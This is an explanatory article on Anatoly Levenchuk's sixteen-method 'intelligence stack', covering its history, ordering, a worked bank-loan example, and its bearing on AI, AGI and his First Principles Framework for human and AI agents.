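# Anatoly Levenchuk's intelligence stack: a layered account of thinking in people and machines

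## What does Levenchuk mean by intelligence, and why describe it as a stack?

The intelligence stack (in Russian, интеллект-стек) is an account of general intelligence by the Russian systems engineer Anatoly Levenchuk. In his view, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it has mastered a small set of ways of thinking that work in any subject. Levenchuk orders them so that the lower ones help to explain the higher ones. The stack now has sixteen entries, starting at the bottom with conceptualization (picking objects out of a background and naming them) and continuing through mathematics, physics and logic to ethics, rhetoric and, at the top, systems engineering. Levenchuk uses it as a curriculum for engineers and managers, and as a description of what any strong thinker must be able to do, whether a person, an AI system or an organisation of both.

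Levenchuk came to the subject from consulting. According to Ontolog Forum's short biography, *Anatoly Levenchuk*, he has advised government agencies and large companies on strategy for more than thirty years, and from 2008 to 2011 was principal consultant on the reform of systems engineering in the nuclear industry. Systems engineering is the discipline of designing and building complex wholes, such as airliners. He founded the Russian chapter of INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, and has written textbooks on systems thinking, methodology and management. He is also scientific head of the School of System Management, known in English as Aisystant. In his slides for the school, *Системное мышление в инженерии предприятий* ("Systems thinking in enterprise engineering"), he says its mission is to make systems thinking an accessible working tool, and complains that everyone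 else teaches only "antique" thinking.

### How the list reached sixteen

Levenchuk was teaching systems thinking well before he described it as part of a stack. In Aisystant's *Introduction* to his course on the subject, he counts nine rewrites since 2014. The stack first appears in the fifth, in August 2020, when he revised the text to show where systems thinking belongs among the other fundamental methods. He had just taught a course called "Education for the Educated 2020". He gave a conference talk on the place of systems thinking in the stack that same month, and again in October. The abstracts in his speaker profile, SQA Days' *Левенчук Анатолий*, describe the stack as a set of modern "transdisciplines" for strengthening intelligence and count systems thinking as one of them. A transdiscipline is a body of theory that supplies concepts to many other disciplines.

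A book with the same title as the course came out that summer. A reader's review, *Education for educated 2020*, explains that there are thousands of applied disciplines and far fewer transdisciplines, so studying a few well-chosen transdisciplines should bring the most benefit for the effort.

One early list had only six entries: ontology and communication, scientific thinking, computational thinking, systems thinking, praxeology (economics) and ethics. Systems World Club's *Transdisciplinarity and method*, an article on the school community's site, credits this list to the school. The article is undated, but it counts seventy years of Formula 1 pit stops from 1950, which puts it at about 2020. By July 2023, when Levenchuk gave a talk called "Intellect stack for engineers and managers", the list had sixteen entries. Aisystant's *Conceptual Minimum of a Modern Person*, a chapter of the 2024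 version of the course, has the same sixteen in the same order.

The most telling change between the two lists is that systems thinking, which appears with ontology and ethics in the list of six, is missing from the list of sixteen. Aisystant's *Intellect-Stack and Systems Thinking* explains the omission by describing systems thinking as a group of techniques that draws on several methods. The list of sixteen also drops praxeology and adds mathematics and physics. Those additions are a little surprising, since the Systems World Club article presents the six as a replacement for STEM. Computational and scientific thinking seem to have been split into narrower entries such as algorithmics, logic, rationality and research.

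Other revisions changed how Levenchuk describes the methods. The 2022 edition added material on thinking that does not depend on the size of its objects or on the thinker being human. It was also based on a newer version of the systems approach, which *Toward an Ontology for Third Generation Systems Thinking* (Levenchuk, 2023) describes. In December 2023 he renamed the stack a stack of *methods* and banned the word "technologies" from the course in favour of "tools".

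Terms vary in the English translations more than this history explains. Some of the variation comes from the translators, who render the same entry as "composure", "coherence" and "concentration", and some comes from Levenchuk himself. In Aisystant's *Features of presenting educational material*, he defends long strings of synonyms such as "method/practice/activity/style/culture" as a teaching device. Because no single word fully expresses the concept, students have to pay attention to the concept itself.

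### Intelligence, problems and tasks

Levenchuk defines intelligence in two ways and treats them as one. Aisystant's *System thinking as a strong/universal/common* describes it as a set of skills in thinking by fundamental methods. It also describes it as the ability to quickly solve problems new to the agent in any subject, or in Levenchuk's phrase, to "translate problems into tasks". Intelligence consists of the skills and shows in the ability, but the definition doesn't guarantee that the two go together. Someone might practise all sixteen methods and still freeze when faced with a new problem, or handle new problems very well without having studied any of the methods.

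The second case seems quite ordinary in the school's introductory material. According to Aisystant's *Intellect Stack and Self-Development Stack*, everyone has an innate intellect that first develops through practice, as children learn to crawl, walk and speak, and theory becomes important only later. The stack is therefore better read as an account of how intelligence becomes strong than of where it comes from.

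Levenchuk uses the words "problem" and "task" in narrow senses. A problem is a situation in which it is unclear what to do, including which method to use or even which subject the difficulty belongs to. A task is work with a known method and known resources, which can be given to a single performer who has those resources and has mastered that method. The distinction has little to do with difficulty, since a task may take years of hard work and a problem may have an easy answer once somebody recognizes what kind of problem it is.

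Levenchuk illustrates the move from one to the other with a rule from a bank's staff handbook that minors do not get loans. A foreign customer applies who is an adult under local law but a minor under the law of his own country. The handbook does not cover this case, so the clerk has a problem and must decide whether the applicant is a minor, whether someone halfway through registration is a client, and which of the bank's dozens of similar products count as loans. Levenchuk adds that a programmer automating the rule could not answer these questions either, because they lie outside software engineering.

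He leaves the case there, but his scheme suggests how it would continue. The first step is strategizing, his word for finding a method that will overcome the problem. The clerk and her manager might work out that the answer depends on whose law defines a minor, so the method they need is legal interpretation and not, say, a closer look at the applicant's income. Planning starts only after that, and means matching resources to the chosen method and dividing the work into tasks. The bank's lawyer gets two days to write an opinion, a product manager lists what counts as a loan, and the clerk amends the handbook. Each of them knows how to do their part, and the next foreign applicant's case will be a task from the start.

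Problems therefore turn into tasks over time, for whole societies as well as for banks. Levenchuk says that avoiding death from hunger and cold has become a task, as have some diseases, while other diseases and biological immortality are still problems.

These examples are ambiguous about who lacks the method. For the diseases, nobody has one, so somebody must invent it. Elsewhere Levenchuk says intelligence is needed for anything its possessor has not yet encountered, and then the method may already be in a textbook the person has not read. Most problems at work are probably like this. For them, intelligence means finding the right textbook and learning from it quickly. This is close to the 2020 book's idea of intelligence, which the reader's review describes as the ability to grasp a new area quickly.

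Levenchuk argues that general theory speeds this up by making an unfamiliar situation partly familiar in advance. Each trade has its own concepts, such as "client" and "loan" in banking, but more general ones apply in every trade: role, method, system, part, whole. An IT specialist who has to make sense of transport operations knows none of the local vocabulary, but can ask from the first day who plays which role, what methods they use, and what system they are creating. The general concepts also help to catch mistakes, since a description of an organisation that does not show what is part of what has probably gone wrong. They do not replace knowledge of the trade. In Aisystant's example, systems thinking will help a pianist solve playing problems more quickly, but the pianist still has to learn to play the piano.

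### Transdisciplines, methods and tools

Mathematics is the school's standard example of a transdiscipline, because physics and chemistry state their results in its language. The term describes a relation between theories. According to Systems World Club, systems thinking is a transdiscipline for management and engineering, and ontology, the theory of what kinds of things there are and how to describe them, is a transdiscipline for systems thinking. Such chains could presumably be extended much further in both directions. The stack is Levenchuk's selection of the theories that support the widest range of others.

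A *method*, in his usage, is a theory together with the tools that support it. An applied method does one kind of work. Accounting has a theory and it has software, and the two together produce a balance sheet, which neither would produce alone. A fundamental method has the same make-up, except that its theory is a transdiscipline and its tools are mostly aids to writing and modelling: a notebook, a table, a simulation. People usually name methods after the theory, and Aisystant gives a reason for this. One can swap one modelling program for another and the theory stays as it was. (Microscopy, named after its instrument, is an exception.)

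Treating tools as part of a method changes what counts as being intelligent. If a method includes its tools, then someone who knows the theory of logic but never writes an argument down has not mastered logic as a method. Levenchuk accepts this, writing in Aisystant's chapter on the conceptual minimum that anyone deep in thought who is making no notes and building no models is "definitely doing something wrong", because one person's biological memory is not enough. The intelligence he describes is therefore usually that of a person with a notebook or a computer, rather than a brain alone. Learning a method then requires both studying the theory and practising with the tool until its use is fluent.

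Levenchuk also requires a fundamental method to be scale-free and not specific to humans. "Scale-free", a term he takes from physics, means that the method applies to objects of any size and processes of any duration. Molecular biology is little help with engines, and engine building is little help with proteins, but reasoning about parts and wholes works for both, and for galaxies. It also applies to processes as short as a femtosecond laser pulse or as long as billions of years of evolution. Because the method must not be specific to humans, the thinker may be anything that can apply it and set out its starting data, models and results, including an AI system or a whole firm. This requirement excludes any technique that works only because of some quirk of human psychology.

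### What the order claims

Levenchuk pictures the stack as sheets of paper piled on one another. His definition of the order requires only that each method be easier to explain with the help of the methods below it. Lower methods are also more abstract, so it is harder to see how they affect a given situation.

Levenchuk sometimes makes a stronger claim. In the 2024 text, he says that students cannot take up rhetoric without knowing the theory of concepts, logic and ethics, just as nobody learns integrals before arithmetic. This makes those subjects strict prerequisites rather than aids to explanation, which is hard to believe as it stands because many persuasive speakers have never studied logic. He could reply that these speakers have picked up enough logic without calling it that, or that what they practise isn't rhetoric in his sense, but the claim would then be difficult to test.

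Levenchuk qualifies this in his more careful statements. In Aisystant's *Composition of thinking methods of the intellect stack*, he calls the order "quite conditional", admits that it is not very clear which method supports which, and explains that he chose both the set and the sequence mainly to make teaching easier. The school's introductory text also calls the order approximate, and describes the stack as a lattice in which explanations from different theories interweave. For example, semantics is below both mathematics and physics, but Levenchuk explains it as the method that separates physical objects from mathematical ones, so a student needs some idea of the higher entries to understand it. In his view, any text that presents a network of ideas in sequence has to mention some ideas before explaining them, so he advises students to go through the courses twice.

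The order is therefore best read as a syllabus, which only has to be a good way through the material. Other orders may be just as good. Each complication of this kind would count against the order if Levenchuk had meant it as a theory of how the mind is built.

He also expects the list to change significantly as knowledge evolves. The entries are meant to be the best methods available in the current year, and he advises students against using textbooks on scientific thinking or logic from before about 2017. He writes that rival stacks, some of which may already exist, will compete with his own, but he gives no measure for judging whether one stack is better than another.

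Levenchuk is much less cautious in claiming that training matters far more than inborn ability. He grants that hundreds of genes bear on intelligence, but maintains that a trained person without talent will "easily outperform" a gifted person without training, and that "Inborn IQ is not of great importance". His example is Mowgli, who may have been born brilliant but grew up among wolves and would not even be able to speak. In the abstract of the July 2023 talk, he writes that people start life at roughly the same level, at least compared with cats, and that the dramatic differences come later. Both arguments compare trained people with untrained people, so they don't settle how much inborn differences matter among people with the same training.

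## What are the sixteen methods, and how do they work together on a problem?

From the bottom of the stack upwards, the methods in Aisystant's overview run as follows.

| Method | What a student learns | What it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | To pick objects out of a background and name them | Nothing lower in the stack |
| Composure | To keep attention on those objects, chiefly by writing | The named objects |
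| Semantics | To tell physical objects from abstract ones, and both from the signs for them | Objects in attention, and the habit of writing |
| Mathematics | How abstract objects of different types behave | The idea, from semantics, that such objects exist |
| Physics | How physical objects behave, including those that carry information | Mathematical objects as descriptions |
| Theory of concepts | To classify objects by type or by likeness to a typical example, and to relate them to each other | The physics of information; types as mathematical objects |
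| Ontology | To model the world at several levels of abstraction | Types and relations |
| Algorithmics | How computers of any physical kind, brains included, calculate with models | Models from ontology |
| Logic | Which ways of reasoning lead from correct premises to conclusions that fit the world | Models, and reasoning as calculation |
| Rationality | To decide what to do, or what to find out first, under uncertainty | Logical reasoning about causes |
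| Research | To guess at explanations, then criticize and test them | Nearly everything below it |
| Aesthetics | What makes a result beautiful, and how a made object changes the way agents see themselves and the world | Little stated, beyond a link to elegance in research |
| Ethics | Which goals are acceptable and how to pursue them | Rationality, research and the idea of system levels |
| Rhetoric | To persuade others to act, or not to act | A rational model of the situation, ethics, and metaphors from the theory of concepts |
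| Methodology | To describe and compare ways of working | Rhetoric, for how agents reach agreement |
| Systems engineering | To create and change systems of any size for the better | All the other methods |

Levenchuk gives each method a role, as if a specialist practised it. Conceptualization belongs to the poet, "one who gives names". Composure belongs to a cyborg, because Levenchuk doesn't trust a bare brain to stay attentive and wants at least pen and paper to support it. Many of the other terms have roughly their usual meanings, with a practical slant. He values logic mainly as a check on action, so anyone who finds a contradiction in their reasoning should think further before acting on it. His example for rationality is a tiger attack, which leaves about three seconds to choose between watching, running, attacking and thinking of something better.

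### Composure, physics, ethics and methodology

The school uses "composure" to mean keeping attention on chosen objects until the agent reaches its goal, which may be years away, rather than in the everyday sense of calm. According to Aisystant's *Sustaining attention as one of the functions of consciousness*, physical training is relatively easy to keep up for two weeks but hard to keep up for more than a year. Attention always settles on something, so an agent who does not choose where to direct it will drift. If a customer service department neglects its rules for ranking enquiries, staff end up serving whoever complains loudest while the best customers wait.

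The remedy is mostly notes, checklists and other memory outside the brain, which the school calls an exocortex. Aisystant's *Principles of coherence* includes using one among its principles, which the school says apply equally to individuals and societies. But Aisystant's introduction to the same course recommends composure partly because people hold attention differently from machines and need special workarounds. That fits badly with Levenchuk's requirement that a fundamental method should not be specific to humans. Presumably the workarounds belong to the applied side of composure, which the school separates from the fundamental side.

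Levenchuk includes physics in the stack partly because he takes the word "system" from it, rather than from management or computing. In Aisystant's *The course "Systems Thinking" teaches*, systems are physical objects that keep a boundary between themselves and their surroundings and stay stable as those surroundings change. A cell, an airliner and a firm are all systems, but the firm's organisation chart is only a description of one. So anyone who talks about a system should be able to say where and when it exists. Levenchuk also borrows a distinction from the physicist Vitaly Vanchurin, who says that physicists have to test their explanations against measurements, while philosophers' reasoning can lose touch with reality altogether.

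Levenchuk presents ethics as mostly about conflicts between systems of different sizes, such as a person, a country and humanity. He asks whether it would be right to kill a group of people infected with a fatal virus to save everyone else. He also contrasts those who would let a country disappear as long as its people live with those who would preserve every country even if only a couple of people survived in each. He uses "conscience" to mean the role that looks for the best compromise across levels. He doesn't say how much each level should count, so the method helps to lay out a dilemma more than to settle it. *Managing complexity*, a free Open University course on the systems approach, also teaches that what is good at one level might be bad at another, and adds that whoever chooses a standpoint takes responsibility for the choice.

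Methodology usually means the study of scientific method. Levenchuk assigns that subject to research and uses "methodology" for the study of ways of working in general, from building rockets to growing oats. In Aisystant's *What is methodology*, he says that methodology shows people how to look at an activity, while systems engineering tells them what to do. He also calls it praxeology, so the praxeology in the early list of six has not disappeared entirely. Its most useful idea is probably the role. Once a bank has described what a loan officer does, it can discuss and improve that work regardless of who does it. Levenchuk wants methodology to apply at every scale, but he admits in Aisystant's *Methodology and Systems Thinking* that its treatment of communities and societies is underdeveloped, and his course leaves them out.

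### The loan rule, method by method

In Aisystant's text, the bank's rule that minors do not get loans raises more questions than who is a minor, who is a client and what a loan is. Levenchuk also asks at what moment approval happens and, supposing the rule was translated from Tamil, how anyone can be sure the translator got it right. He does not say which method answers which question. His descriptions of the methods suggest the answers below, but he gives them himself only where he is named.

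The question about Tamil belongs to semantics, which distinguishes the word in the handbook from the people it refers to. A translator may have picked a word that covers a slightly different group. The question of who is a minor needs the theory of concepts as well. "Minor" describes a relation between a person, a legal system and a date, rather than a property of the person alone, so the clerk needs a lawyer to say whose law applies.

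"Client" is a role, so methodology deals with it. Levenchuk explains roles in Aisystant's *Functional and Constructive Considerations of the Same System* with the example of Hamlet, who exists only while an actor is playing him. By the same reasoning, an applicant becomes a client when they take on that role in the bank's procedures, and the bank has to specify the step at which this happens. It might be when the applicant hands over a passport, or only when the account opens.

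The bank uses ontology to decide which products are loans. It needs a criterion, for example that the customer receives money now and must repay it later. Under this criterion, an overdraft is a loan and a plain debit card is not. A debit card with an overdraft attached has to be split into two products.

The moment of approval is less obvious. Aisystant's *Key Concepts of the Systems Approach* counts events as physical objects, so an approval must happen at some place and time. It could be the credit committee's vote, the signature on the contract or the transfer of the money. If the applicant turns eighteen between the vote and the transfer, whether they were eighteen at approval depends on which event counts as the approval.

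With those answers, algorithmics can turn the rule into a procedure that a programmer can write in an afternoon: refuse if the product is a loan and the applicant's age at the approval event is below the age of majority under the chosen law.

Logic applies if the handbook also promises equal treatment to everyone who is an adult under local law. The foreign applicant then qualifies under one rule but not the other, and by Levenchuk's standard, the clerk should not act until somebody has removed the contradiction. Rationality helps the manager decide whether a legal opinion is worth the delay. Levenchuk himself brings in ethics by asking whether a refusal infringes the foreigner's rights. A multi-level treatment would weigh those rights against the bank's risk of signing a contract it cannot enforce and the home country's interest in protecting its young people from debt.

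The bank uses methodology again at the end, when it writes the new procedure and says who performs each step, and rhetoric may help persuade the product managers to accept it. Aesthetics has no obvious role, but composure matters throughout because someone has to keep the list of open questions until every one has an answer.

An experienced bank lawyer would ask most of these questions without having heard of the stack. The example shows that the stack's headings can sort the questions, but not that they would lead anyone to ask them. The questions could also be sorted differently. "Client", for example, could just as well go under ontology, which also deals with types and their boundaries.

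### Three levels of modelling

Levenchuk expects people to do much of this thinking in tables. He prefers tables to diagrams of boxes and arrows, which he regards as a popular idea of modelling. In Aisystant's *Transition to the use of thinking*, he says that every table involves at least three levels, of which only two appear on the page. A bank's tables might contain these examples:

| Level | Where it is | A person | An activity |
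|---|---|---|---|
| Object | In the cell | Anna Petrova | Check on application 212 |
| Type in the applied field | In the column heading | Loan officer | Credit check |
| Type of that type, from the stack | In the head of whoever made the table | Role | Method |

He calls the levels the model, the meta-model and the meta-meta-model. The column headings come from textbooks on the trade or from the company's regulations. The highest level comes from the stack, and people who use it generally don't mention it to colleagues who have not studied systems thinking.

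The hidden level helps catch mistakes. Suppose "income verification" appears in the "Loan officer" column. The column should list those who play the role, but income verification is a method, so the bank has written down what must happen without saying who does it. The mistake may be easy to miss because everyone in the bank knows both terms.

Levenchuk thinks this helps only when it is quick. In his view, someone who needs three days to fill in a table is not yet thinking systemically, while someone who needs five minutes is. He compares the difference to reading a foreign language with and without a dictionary.

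### Why systems thinking is not a layer

Systems thinking is not one of the sixteen methods because its concepts already belong to others. The concept of a system comes from physics. Levels come from ontology, which arranges objects as parts of larger wholes. Roles come from methodology, as does the idea that one system can create another. The distinction between a system and the documents about it comes from semantics. A student who has learned these ideas from the separate methods and can use them together is thinking systemically.

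Systems thinking holds the selection together by directing attention. Levenchuk's example in Aisystant's text is a tree swaying in the wind. Someone studying how far it bends ignores its photosynthesis and the bird nesting in its hollow, though both continue. A systems thinker shifts attention between the whole tree, its parts and its surroundings while keeping the other levels in mind. Levenchuk says one could treat systems thinking as a synthesis of conceptualization and composure, since it consists of picking out objects and then keeping track of them.

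This explanation is reasonable, but it does not distinguish systems thinking from the methods that do get a layer. He says that research needs no concepts beyond those of the methods below it, and that engineering draws on every other method, so either could also be described as a selection. He may keep them as layers because each has its own aim, new explanations for research and a changed world for engineering, but he does not give that as a rule.

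Levenchuk uses a pair of scissors to show several methods at work on one object. In the factory, the scissors consist of two halves and a screw. In use, they consist of a blade block, which cuts, and a handle, which the user holds. The two sets of parts do not match one to one, since each half includes a blade and part of the handle. The factory's list is enough to assemble the scissors but not to know what they are for, and the user's list is not enough to make them.

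Levenchuk calls the factory's view *constructive* and the user's view *functional*. He treats them as views of one object because both sets of parts fill the same region of space and time. This principle is called *4D extensionalism*, with time as the fourth dimension. Aisystant's *Alternative options for the main types of system partitioning* takes the functional, constructive and location views from an international standard, IEC 81346-1:2022, and adds cost as a fourth.

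Time matters more when a role outlasts the thing that performs it. The "pump for watering the third floor" may be one machine this year and another next year. The role continues after the first machine is scrapped, so the two coincide only while that machine does the job. Levenchuk accepts the further consequence that the role-object stops existing while no machine is working and exists again when a new one starts. This sounds odd, but it prompts an engineer to ask what is currently performing any given function.

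### Does the order hold?

The scissors example uses physics, ontology and methodology at once, although Levenchuk puts methodology eight places above ontology in the stack. Aisystant calls the arrangement of methods a lattice, and some of the overlaps between them are circular.

Composure and rationality depend on each other. Composure is second from the bottom and rationality is eight places higher, so by Levenchuk's order a student needs composure to learn rationality. But a student also needs some rationality to learn composure. Aisystant's *Concentration as a Discipline* says that what is important is a matter for rationality, not composure, yet nobody can discuss keeping attention on important things without understanding what is important. Similarly, Aisystant's *Building models* says that managing attention well requires models, which students learn to build several layers further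 up.

Methodology and the systems approach also depend on each other. Systems thinking takes roles and methods of work from methodology, while methodology uses the systems approach to describe how agents create systems. The school makes its systems thinking course a prerequisite for the methodology course, and handles this circular dependence by including some basic methodology in the systems thinking course.

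Levenchuk's reply that he chose the order to make teaching easier answers the logical objection to the circles, since a teacher can introduce an idea roughly and refine it later. It also means that the order should be judged against how the school teaches. According to the contents list in Aisystant's *Systems Thinking Education*, the first semester starts with composure before reaching the selection of objects, which is part of conceptualization. It continues with signs and language, then types and relations, returns to attention at length, and finishes with research and persuasive speech. No heading in that semester mentions mathematics, physics, aesthetics or ethics. A later course called "Intelligence Stack" surveys the methods themselves and may follow the official order more closely, but beginners evidently do not study the stack one layer at a time.

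A coarser order is easier to defend. People have to pick out objects before they can sort them into types, and they need some model of a situation before they can check their reasoning about it. The exact position of each method matters less. Aesthetics, for example, could move several places without changing Levenchuk's explanations, because he does not use it to explain ethics, rhetoric or methodology.

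## What does the stack say about AI, and what would AGI need?

Levenchuk describes people, AI systems and organisations in the same terms because he regards thinking as computation done by something physical. Each is an agent with an organism (its hardware) and a personality (the set of skills that run on it). In Aisystant's *Temptation of complexity*, he likens a single skill to one application within the agent's software. He uses "thinking" narrowly to mean the computation done by the skills that make up intelligence, and broadly to mean the computation done by any skill, including playing the piano.

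An agent's hardware includes its body, notes, instruments and even the resources it owns, and it has to be physical. Levenchuk treats software as a description, and warns beginners against saying that the system they are building is a program. By that standard, the agent is the computer running a language model, together with any tools it can use, rather than the file containing everything the model has learned. Levenchuk does not draw this conclusion in that text, but it follows from his rule.

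In computer science, a universal computer can carry out any possible computation if it has enough memory and time. Levenchuk extends this idea to a universal "creator", which can make any possible change to physical objects if it has enough energy and time. He counts humans as universal creators. The computer is the part of a creator that works out which changes to make.

The boundary between thinking and acting is less clear. In Aisystant's *Criteria of strong thinking*, Levenchuk counts turning one's head to look at something, or even sending a robot to the Moon to look, as part of thinking. But in Aisystant's chapter on agents, he is unsure whether building the spacecraft would count. He also admits people still dispute what "thinking" means for an organisation.

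### Treating AI systems as agents

In Aisystant's *Intelligent agents in systems*, Levenchuk says people can reason about an AI system as they do about each other only if it has a certain level of agency. It must predict future states of itself and the world, think of ways to improve them, choose the best idea, and plan and carry it out. Above that level, he says, reasoning about AI, people and organisations is "the same thinking".

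Engineers can design a water tower, make its parts and assemble them, but Levenchuk says this approach fails with people and with AI systems that can learn. The parts of a rocket don't try to persuade each other to fly somewhere else, but agents often do this sort of thing, so he recommends teaching them rather than assembling them. He compares managing a small group of agents to gardening, where the gardener knows every plant, and managing a large one to forestry, where the forester can prevent fires but does not decide where each tree grows.

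AI also has a place inside the stack. Algorithmics covers calculation by any kind of physical computer, so the learning algorithms behind modern AI would belong there. Levenchuk calls AI algorithms "universal" in passing, in contrast to ordinary corporate software, presumably because one learning algorithm can acquire many skills. He says more about semantics, which AI has already changed. Traditional theories of signs treat each sign as a separate unit, whereas a neural network represents a word's meaning as a pattern across many numbers. Levenchuk regards these patterns as an alternative to the older theories, so progress in AI can change what students of the stack should learn.

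### What AGI would need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Levenchuk's course texts similarly define "strong" intelligence as comparable to a human's and potentially applicable to any subject.

The course's direct remarks about advanced AI are brief. In the 2024 edition, Levenchuk writes that only educated people are currently "intellectual agents", but that AI systems are "getting closer to them". He also says that a "civilized AI" would share a minimum of thinking skills, including systems thinking, with a civilized person. By "civilized" he means using the best methods people have already worked out, rather than improvising. He mentions superintelligence, as a hybrid of computer and human intelligences, in a list of things people might build that includes an airliner and a nappy manufacturer. He does not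 explain how the hybrid would work.

The requirements for AGI below are inferences from his wider account.

The first is universality. A system that can only plan crops or design lenses has an applied skill, however well it does the job. A general system must also handle problems when it does not know which subject they belong to, and learn whatever applied methods they require.

AGI would also need the fundamental methods, but Levenchuk's definition doesn't make clear in what form. A model might solve unfamiliar problems in every subject even if no one could identify sixteen separate skills inside it.

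AGI would also need tools. Levenchuk says that a "naked thinking computer" needs support just as a naked brain does. He adds that computers already use other computers, and perhaps even people. For a language model, this support would mean external memory, programs for calculation and simulation, and a way to check its conclusions against the world. A test without any of these tools would measure only part of what he calls intelligence.

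The fourth requirement, ethics, is the most unusual because Levenchuk treats it as part of intelligence rather than as a safeguard added afterwards. A system that could run a company brilliantly but had no grasp of which goals were acceptable would lack one of the sixteen methods. This would make it less intelligent by definition without making it less dangerous. The definition gives no reason to expect a system to become more ethical as its other abilities improve. Even mastering the method might not be enough, since an agent can understand an ethical conflict well and still act badly.

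The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. Both he and Levenchuk put more weight on handling new problems than on performing familiar ones, but they differ over how to treat prior training. Suppose two people learn to run a warehouse equally well in a month, and one of them has spent three years studying the stack. Levenchuk would expect that training to speed up the learning, and would count it as part of the person's intelligence. Chollet's measure would adjust for it as a head start, so the untrained person might be rated more intelligent.

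The same issue arises with AI models, which bring extensive prior training to any new problem. Under Levenchuk's account, they get full credit for any general methods they learned from that training. Chollet's account is better suited to judging how well they would learn something their training had not prepared them for.

As of late 2026, the 2024 estimate that AI was "getting closer" to educated people is out of date, at least in some fields. The strongest models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. An open mathematical problem is a problem in Levenchuk's strict sense, because nobody knows which method will work, so solving one counts as evidence of intelligence by his definition. These results do not show that the models are as good in every subject or that they have mastered ethics.

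### The bitter lesson

Those models reached this level because their developers trained them on vast amounts of data with vast amounts of computing power, not because they studied conceptualization, then composure, then semantics. In the history of AI, general methods that use more computing power tend to beat systems built on hand-made rules, a pattern the AI researcher Richard Sutton named the "bitter lesson" in 2019. If general reasoning can emerge this way, a curriculum of named disciplines looks unnecessary, at least for machines.

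Levenchuk's account of supposedly self-taught geniuses could answer part of this objection. He says that they are usually well read and took their patterns of thought from books. Language models may likewise have learned much of the stack without a syllabus, since their training data includes centuries of work by mathematicians, logicians and scientists. This would support the claim that general intelligence uses the stack's methods, but not the claim that a learner needs to study them by name.

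Another of his arguments applies less well to machines. In Aisystant's *Emergence and division of labor*, he estimates that learning a method of work to a professional standard takes at least a year, so an agent can learn about thirty in thirty years, out of thousands or tens of thousands. He concludes that both people and AI have to specialize, and he values general thinking partly because it speeds up the learning of each new method. But the one-year estimate applies to people. A large model learns some law, medicine and programming in the same training run, and its developers can then copy it, so it has less need for general thinking as a way to learn each method faster.

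Levenchuk responds directly to Sutton, and largely agrees with him, in his First Principles Framework (FPF), a long written specification of reasoning patterns for people and AI models. Its *Preface (non-normative)* sets a default of preferring a general method that improves with scale to a specialized rule of thumb. The exceptions are when a binding rule forbids the general method, or when a test at two or more scales shows the specialized method doing better in the range that matters. A delivery firm, for example, might compare its dispatcher's rule of thumb with a general route-planning program at a small and a large computing budget, and keep the rule of thumb only if it did better at budgets the firm was likely to use.

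In FPF, Levenchuk similarly prefers to give AI agents a short list of constraints rather than a step-by-step script. The list states which tools the agent may use, how much time and money it may spend, what it must never do, when to consult someone and what to record. Within those limits, the agent decides how to do the task. If safety or regulation requires a fixed procedure, the team writes down why it made an exception.

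This differs from the 2024 course, in which Levenchuk praises fast "thinking on rails" and warns against inventing new patterns of thought for each problem. In the course he recommends the same methods to AI, which weakens the possible reply that the rails are for people, who need practised habits because they think slowly.

Levenchuk (2026) also replies, in *First Principles Framework (FPF)*, that however strong AI becomes, a project still has to settle what counts as evidence, who may rely on an answer, when a claim is out of date and what work anyone has authorized. This is persuasive about authorization, since being able to do something does not give an agent permission to do it. It is weaker on the rest, because a strong enough model might judge evidence and notice stale claims better than the people using FPF, and might not need FPF to do it. Even if he is right on every point, that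 is a reason to keep careful records around AI rather than to use the stack to build it.

### How FPF works

Levenchuk names himself as FPF's author, "with AI-agent assistance". He describes the July 2026 version as an "eternal alpha", already in use on working projects but still changing. Each of its patterns sets out a recurring problem, the competing considerations and a solution, and ends with a checklist. People can use the patterns as a writing discipline, or attach the specification to an AI assistant and ask for help in plain language. Levenchuk gives the example of a team deciding whether to buy, fine-tune or build a set of AI agents for its product. FPF should keep the team from arguing about cost, safety and architecture all at once before it has agreed which options it is comparing.

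Three of its mechanisms show how this is supposed to work.

The first fixes the meaning of words within a stated context. A bank's marketing department may call anyone who opens its app a client, while the lending department means someone who has signed a contract. FPF allows both meanings, but anyone who moves a claim from one department to the other has to state how closely the meanings match and what the translation loses. A context can also specify how to treat missing information. Someone missing from a party's guest list may still come, but an airline treats anyone missing from a flight manifest as not on board. FPF lets a team declare its list complete for a particular purpose.

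The second mechanism separates role, method and work. Role and method mean much the same as in the stack's methodology, and work is what an agent actually did on a particular occasion. Suppose an AI agent reports that it has tested a payment system. The team should be able to say which agent had the role of tester, what method it used and when the test ran. A plan to test the system, or a fluent description of how to test it, is not evidence that anyone tested it. Under FPF, it is also a problem if the same agent produces a piece of work and reviews it.

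The third mechanism records how far to trust a claim. *Formality* is how rigorously the claim is stated and checked, from a plain check to a machine-verified proof. *Scope* is where it applies, and *reliability* is how well the evidence supports it. A conclusion that depends on several claims can be no more reliable than the least reliable of them. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a shop that wants an AI agent to handle refunds.

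| Claim | Formality | Scope | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent applies the refund policy correctly to test requests | Automated tests | Requests in English | 0.90 |
| The test requests resemble real ones | A manager's judgement | Last spring's customers | 0.40 |
| The payment system carries out the agent's decisions | Machine-verified proof | All refunds | 0.95 |

The conclusion that the agent will handle real refunds correctly depends on all three claims, so FPF caps its reliability at 0.40, the lowest of the three scores, rather than using their average of 0.75. Improving the automated tests would not raise the cap, but comparing the test requests with recent real ones might. The conclusion's reliability could be lower than the cap. If the scores were independent probabilities, the chance of all three claims being true would be 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.34.

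### FPF and the stack

FPF's preface includes its own "Intellect Stack", with five layers instead of sixteen methods: structure and reality, knowledge and reasoning, action and execution, strategy and rationality, and governance and purpose. Levenchuk presents it as a teaching map that readers may enter at any layer, and leaves the full description to a companion text. He does not call FPF a successor to the intelligence stack in the preface or in FPF's July 2026 introduction.

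The stack and FPF both aim to work in any subject and for any kind of agent, and both treat writing as part of thinking. Several of FPF's mechanisms also resemble methods in the stack. For example, fixing meanings within a context is close to semantics and the theory of concepts, and separating roles from methods is close to methodology. The main difference is that someone who uses the stack has to practise its methods until they are fluent in them, whereas a person or an AI model can look up a pattern in FPF when a project needs it.

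Levenchuk considers FPF too cumbersome for small tasks with quick, easy feedback, and concedes that an expert working alone on a well-defined problem may do just as well without it. He expects it to help when many people have to combine their work, keep it consistent for years or prove that it is safe.

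## Is there evidence that learning or loading such methods improves thinking?

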